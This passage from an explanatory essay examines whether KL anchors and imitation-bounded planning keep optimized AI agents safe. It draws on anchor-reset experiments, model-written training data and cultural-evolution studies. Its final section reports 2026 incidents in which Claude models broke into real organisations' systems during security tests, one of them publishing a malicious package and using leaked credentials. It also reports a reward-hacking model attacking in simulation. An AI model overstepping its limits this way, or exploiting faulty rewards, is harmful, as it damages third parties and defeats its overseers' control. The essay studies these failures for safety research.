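| Instructions, Qwen, 1.5 billion | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen, 3 billion | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets helped a great deal in three of the four summary experiments and hardly at all in the instruction experiments. When the researchers repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction experiment from scratch, resets won 42.4% to 38.5% in the run with the most accurate reward model and lost 22.3% to 25.1% in another run.

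Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets help only by weakening the penalty. They compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed anchor at β = 0.06, which should lead to the same policy after five rounds. By then the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. Keeping the original anchor and lowering β step by step helped less than resets did. Their explanation is that the reward gradient shrinks late in each round, as the policy settles on a broad plateau where the proxy is more accurate, and the next round starts from there.

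Resets can therefore improve average answers even when the proxy is imperfect. But these experiments did not measure how often the models did rare, harmful things, and the compounding calculation fully applies to those.

### Text written by models

An anchor can also move without anyone resetting it, because developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. For example, the starting model in *Scaling Up RL* had learned to reason from solutions written by DeepSeek's R1, which had already been through reinforcement learning. The starting model had therefore moved away from human writing before the first of the eight runs. Model output also shaped the new training data, since the researchers kept only the science problems on which GPT-4o judged that R1's answer agreed with the textbook's.

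Even a small share of model-written text in the anchor's training data can matter. Suppose people take the rare action 0.01% of the time and a model optimized for one round takes it 1.4% of the time. If a tenth of the next anchor's training data comes from that model, the new anchor gives the action a probability of about 0.15%, fifteen times the human rate. Another round of optimization at β = 2 raises it to 17%. The agent's measured divergence would not include the part of the departure from human behavior that was already in the anchor. To catch or prevent this, developers would have to measure from an older model or train the anchor only on text they know people wrote.

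### People who improve what they do not understand

Human societies also start each round where the last one finished. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human power rests largely on know-how that people inherit and could not have worked out alone. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* describes one of his examples, the preparation of manioc, a root that can be poisonous. Generations of cooks have followed the inherited steps without understanding what many of them are for.

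In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether a technique can improve when nobody understands it. They gave French students a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two designs and their speeds. Each student then took a ten-question test on which of two wheels would be faster.

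Average speed rose from about 124 metres per hour for the first students to 146 for the fifth, out of a possible 154 or so. Scores on the test stayed at about 4.5 out of ten. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels improved no faster. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Students who inherited a theory about how the weight was spread around the axle tried mainly balanced wheels and learned less about the position of the centre of mass, which also mattered.

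Later work has qualified this result without overturning it. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology* cites a similar study in which understanding did speed up improvement. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* reports that participants in a Gothenburg version of the wheel experiment brought general technical knowledge to the supposedly unfamiliar device, and that successive generations narrowed the options by elimination. So the students had some guidance in their search, even if they could not explain what they found.

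According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, selective copying of successful solutions is enough for this kind of improvement. The arithmetic is the same as for anchor resets. Suppose learners copy each practice in proportion to how common it is, multiplied by a factor w for how attractive its results are. After k generations, a practice's share of the population is proportional to its original share times wᵏ. If one person in 10,000 starts with a practice that is twice as attractive as the alternative, it reaches 62% of the population in 14 generations, even though each learner only copies somebody, with a mild preference for success.

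Artificial agents can accumulate skills in this way too. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained agents in generations. Each new agent could watch the best agent of the previous generation, but less and less often, until it had to act alone. It earned reward only for its own performance, not for imitating. The tasks were to learn a sequence of digits, to visit goals in the right order and to find a short route between cities. In all three, successive generations outperformed a single agent with the same total experience. On the digit task, agents that had learned from one earlier generation beat a single agent trained for as long as five generations.

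In one version of the experiment, Cook and colleagues first taught agents to learn from an artificial expert that made deliberate mistakes. When the expert was too accurate, the agents relied on copying and later generations improved less, but when it was too erratic, the agents never learned to copy usefully. The agents could depart from their predecessors as far as their reward encouraged, so the experiment shows how much accumulation across generations can add to capability, but not whether limiting each generation's departure would have kept the agents safe.

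### Testing the analogy

The human record suggests an argument for imitation-bounded planning. People mostly copy, which keeps their plans close to tested practice and so limits the harm they do. An AI held close to human behaviour would therefore do limited harm too.

People get most of their techniques from others, but nothing confines them to those techniques. Programmers in the MathWorks contests submitted entirely new programs when they thought these would score higher, and experiments on learning when to copy suggest that people learn from reward whether to follow or ignore a majority. For people, common practice is a starting point more than a limit. A defender can reply that most departures are small and that even bold ones reuse inherited parts, as the Gothenburg participants did. Designers can also enforce a limit that no person has to obey. That is a good defence of the design,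 but it weakens the analogy, because the safety would come from the enforced limit and human history contains no test of one.

Over many rounds, plans can end up far from tested practice even if each is close to the one before. A group can optimize without any of its members trying to, and the wheel became nearly as fast as physics allowed without anyone understanding it. The best reply is that human generations are slow enough that a harmful change usually shows its effects, and people have time to object, before others build on it. Training rounds are much faster. Liu and colleagues used about 16,000 hours of processor time on 32 processors, which is roughly three weeks for all eight runs, and they checked progress with test scores. More of the reply would apply to AI if developers paused after each round to look for harm.

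Testing also shows only what works under the conditions tested. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* raises this limit as an objection to learning without understanding. Someone who follows a recipe without knowing the reasons for its steps will do well until the ingredients or surroundings change, and then cannot tell which steps to adapt. An anchored agent has the same difficulty in a new situation, because human practice contains no tested answer for it to stay close to.

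The link from tested practice to limited harm is weaker still. Doctors passed on bloodletting for centuries, and societies copied slavery from one another. Selection favours practices that spread, and a practice can spread because it benefits the people who use it at everyone else's expense. The strongest answer is that anchoring is meant to provide only relative safety. An anchored agent would mostly do familiar kinds of harm, for which societies already have laws, police and habits of suspicion, and a quantilizer's guarantee requires only that human disasters are rare. But this holds only for a fixed anchor. People went from spears to nuclear weapons by accumulating know-how, without any great change in their motives, and the worst harm that one ordinary human decision could cause grew as they did so.

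AI developers also have an advantage over societies, which cannot hold themselves to the practices of 1800, because they can store the original model and measure every later version against it. But keeping an agent close to that model limits its capability. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* gives the hypothetical example of chimpanzees refining the way they bite branches into spears. Better biting techniques make sharper spears for a while, but biting crushes and dampens the wood, which limits how sharp the spears can get. To make them any sharper, the chimpanzees would have to exploit some other natural phenomenon. An agent held near the original model could likewise refine what people already do, but it would seldom make that kind of change, and its developers would have to decide each time whether to permit one.

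### Reckless behaviour in the 2026 incidents

Recent failures by models of the scale now deployed offer a rough check on these arguments. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

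Anthropic found that the models pursued their task recklessly and explained away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. They did not pursue any goal beyond the exercise or try to hide what they had done. When the company recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models.

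The incidents show that an agent can do serious damage by pursuing its assigned goal too hard, the danger that imitation-bounded planning addresses. They also suggest how a human anchor might have failed to help. People who believe they are in a hacking exercise routinely attack computers, and human criminals have published malicious packages, so many of the individual steps may have been fairly likely under such an anchor. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a limit on each action would still have allowed many slightly unusual ones. A responsible person would probably have stopped once the evidence mounted. An anchor would make stopping more likely only if its training data showed how people react to such evidence.

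The assessment offers little evidence that repeated selection caused the recklessness. If each round of training had favoured recklessness, it should have become more common as training went on. But Anthropic found that milder forms of the same biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training to 2.0% late, and it could not identify a single root cause.

The training rewards seem to have mattered. A version of an earlier model, trained to exploit faulty rewards, carried out a simulated attack on another company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models tested did so. Biased reasoning also became less severe when Anthropic added more training tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. These comparisons vary the training tasks but not the anchor, so they do not test whether a KL limit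 would have prevented the break-ins. To find out, developers would have to train the same model with and without a fixed anchor and run both versions through the same faulty exercise.
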